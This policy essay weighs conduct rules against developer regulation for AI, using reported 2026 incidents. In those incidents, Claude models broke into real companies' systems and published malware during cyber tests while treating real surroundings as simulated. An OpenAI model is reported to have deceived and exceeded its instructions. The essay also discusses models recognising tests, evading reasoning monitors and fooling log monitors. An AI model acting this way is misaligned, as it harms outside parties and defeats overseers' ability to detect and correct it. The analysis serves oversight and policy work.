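Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had in fact left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had noticed. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public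 products, because the aim was to measure their underlying ability.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
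| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| An internal research model | Entered one unrelated company's systems | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

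In July Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up, in which Claude had been told that nothing around it was real. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer wants. In September, after a closer study, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. Claude had discounted evidence that it was on the real internet and had pursued its task recklessly. The company found no attempt to conceal anything, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

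Some of the evidence for this new judgement came from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring now, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

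Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The misconfiguration can't explain this incident, because Mythos 5 was meant to have internet access in that test.

Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

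Anthropic traces part of Mythos 5's behaviour to a choice that no outsider could have seen. It trained two versions of the model, and gave one of them impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting round the obstacle. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic chose that one, which it now calls a mistake.

A law against break-ins can punish the result of such a choice, but only a duty on the developer can apply to the choice itself. Even so, an auditor might have approved Anthropic's choice, because the version it chose did only slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, and the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

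### Whether the gap lies in the word "deployed"

Advocates of conduct rules have a good reply, which is that such rules can also apply before release. Entering a computer system without permission is unlawful whether or not the software that did it has been on sale, just as a prototype car has to stop at a red light. If a conduct rule covers only deployed systems, the legislature can extend it to any AI system that is running.

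On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The group alleges that OpenAI violated California's existing computer-access law. It is seeking an injunction, rather than damages, to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

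An injunction would let a conduct rule work in advance, at least against a company that had already been caught once. OpenAI would risk punishment for contempt of court if its agents did the same thing again, though the rule itself would be no stricter.

The reply is persuasive for the four Claude incidents, because in each a model harmed an outsider in a way the law already forbids. Intent would still be a problem, as it was for the furniture maker. Anthropic thought its tests were sealed off from the internet, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that it meant to enter anyone's systems. Negligence fits better, since Anthropic or Irregular could have checked the connection. Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent harm, which would also fit better.

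It's harder to see how anyone would have enforced the rule without Anthropic's help. Of the three organisations in the July account, Anthropic had reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, and Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed it. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR, which is to investigate all four incidents. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. No victim could have ordered that search, and a company that wanted to avoid lawsuits would have had a reason not to run it.

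### Harms that no fine can repair

At a Senate hearing the day after the lawsuit, Josh Hawley argued for liability in a line Liu quotes: "if you break it, you pay for it." Payment can make up for a damaged database, but not for deaths in an epidemic. The judgment-proof problem already weakens the threat of a lawsuit, and the threat does even less when the developer doesn't expect the event, just as nobody at Anthropic expected its tests to reach the internet.

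Conduct rules can do better than Hawley's version, because the law also punishes dangerous acts when they hurt nobody. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed an offence. A legislature could likewise prohibit an AI system from switching off its monitoring or copying itself to computers without permission, and penalise the developer for the first breach even if it does no harm. If catastrophes usually follow smaller breaches of the same kind, such rules would give officials a chance to act in time.

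But most of those breaches would happen on the developer's own computers, so the rule would also have to require the firm to keep logs, search them and report what they contain. A conduct rule also has to forbid a specific act, and some dangerous situations involve no such act until it is too late to prevent the harm. For example, a company might train a model that could design a pathogen and keep it on a badly guarded server. The model has not yet done anything that a conduct rule could forbid. A thief who copies it commits a crime, but may live in a country that will not prosecute.

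The conduct side's reply fails for that kind of danger, even if the rules cover all running systems instead of only deployed ones. Governments already try to prevent dangerous pathogens from escaping by requiring laboratories to have secure buildings and trained staff. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows which pathogens it holds, while an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. That uncertainty is a reason to guard a new model well until the developer has tested it. It is a weaker reason to forbid the training, which might produce a model that finds new medicines and harms nobody.

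### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers also use their models privately, before or instead of releasing them. This is called internal deployment, and its most important form may be AI research. If models help build better models, a company's abilities could grow faster than officials expect, and officials would have no product to inspect.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change, and that METR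 tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust. However, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

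Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four and training runs grow no faster than before, better methods must now contribute three units, which is three times as much. Finding better methods takes both research work and computing power for experiments. A simple model gives the two equal weight:

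pace of better methods = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the pace with the same computing power then takes 3² = 9 times as much research work. Cotra's range is roughly 4 to 9 times, which rises to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. But the answer depends heavily on the weights. If research work had three quarters of the weight, tripling the pace would take only about 4.3 times as much.

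### Why private use matters to regulators

Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration shows up clearly only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted, so a regulator that looked only at released products would have seen little of it. Anthropic's August risk report covered one such model. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

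Officials cannot rely on what companies publish, either. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the August report. According to the public version, AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on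 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic wrote the threshold, assessed itself against it and decided what to tell the public. It also gave METR access, which no law required, but a more secretive company might have published nothing that anyone could check. That strengthens the case for giving a regulator or licensed auditor access to unpublished material.

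Human oversight inside the company may also weaken. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told the Senate hearing that people in a company with automated research would resemble a board of directors whose employees were all AIs. They would depend on explanations written by AI to understand what was happening (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). If a model doing this research had a hidden fault, it could pass the fault on to its successors before any customer had used the model.

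California's SB 53 takes a small step here by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Quarterly reports suit the technology better than yearly audits. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of tasks that models can reliably complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold between yearly audits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed going further, with companies waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Checking whether a company had waited would require access to its internal records.

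### The model OpenAI did not release

Developer regulation often relies on tests that a model must pass before release. A company may hold back a model that falls short even while competing with rivals, as OpenAI did in September 2026. It cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

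OpenAI probably gave something up by cancelling the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says it was expected to be a major improvement, especially in working without human help. A conduct rule for deployed systems could not have required the cancellation, because no customer had yet been deceived.

However, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. It could lower the standard next time, and a rival might have released a similar model. A statute could require every frontier developer to have such a gate, but officials would still need to know what the tests had found. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. That is the right aim, but a gate at release does nothing for safety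 inside the company.

Outside testers see less than the developer does. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it on five tasks. It studied the model's effect on AI research and did not assess its alignment. That was a reasonable use of the time, but a legislator who read that an independent body had tested the model might assume the testing covered much more.

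### Tests that a model can recognise

Test results predict how a model will behave in use only if it behaves the same way during testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it released in November, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of them. If the next version recognises 90%, they will see it in only 0.2%. The score will have improved fivefold even though the model is no safer for its users.

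OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplaces. That may well be a real improvement, since better training could produce both results. But the more often a model recognises tests, the weaker a good score is as evidence that the model is safe to release. A bad score is still a reason to stop a release, which is why the gate worked for GPT-6.1 Astra.

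The Claude incidents show the reverse problem, in which models treated the real world as a test. When Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those runs it had described something about its surroundings as fake. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The models were partly right, since the surroundings were fake. The testing software was also trying to provoke them, and nobody knows what the rates would be on the real internet.

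Making tests more realistic would help with both problems, but a realistic hacking test needs realistic targets, and an internet connection is one way to provide them. Anthropic's earlier audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Its tests now include one, though the next failure may well come from a combination of conditions that nobody has thought of.

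### What monitoring adds

Monitoring after release can catch failures that are too rare to show up in testing. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that performed 100 million tasks a day would fail about 30,000 times a day. Monitoring also covers the tools and instructions that real customers use, in situations that the model can't correctly identify as tests.

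Monitoring has to work quickly to be of much use against irreversible harm. A monitor that checks each action before it happens can stop a break-in, while one that reads the logs afterwards can only help prevent later ones. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the records of the first three incidents. The anti-hacking filters it puts on public models would have blocked all three. Anthropic doesn't use these filters in hacking tests because they would flag the test itself, so the model had the weakest protection during testing, when its developers knew the least about it.

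A monitor that reviewed the logs afterwards did badly on the most serious case. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's working notes led it to treat everything as simulated. When the notes were removed and the monitor saw only the actions, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm in its notes.

Outsiders also need to test developers' monitoring systems. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A regulator could require such exercises at every frontier developer and ask for proof that the company had fixed the weaknesses found.

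This monitoring does not cover copies of published models, so testing before publication matters more for them. On its own servers, Anthropic now uses monitors that halt a training or test run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. If a model could cause irreversible harm, those monitors need to be running when it first gets access to tools, which may be months before its release.
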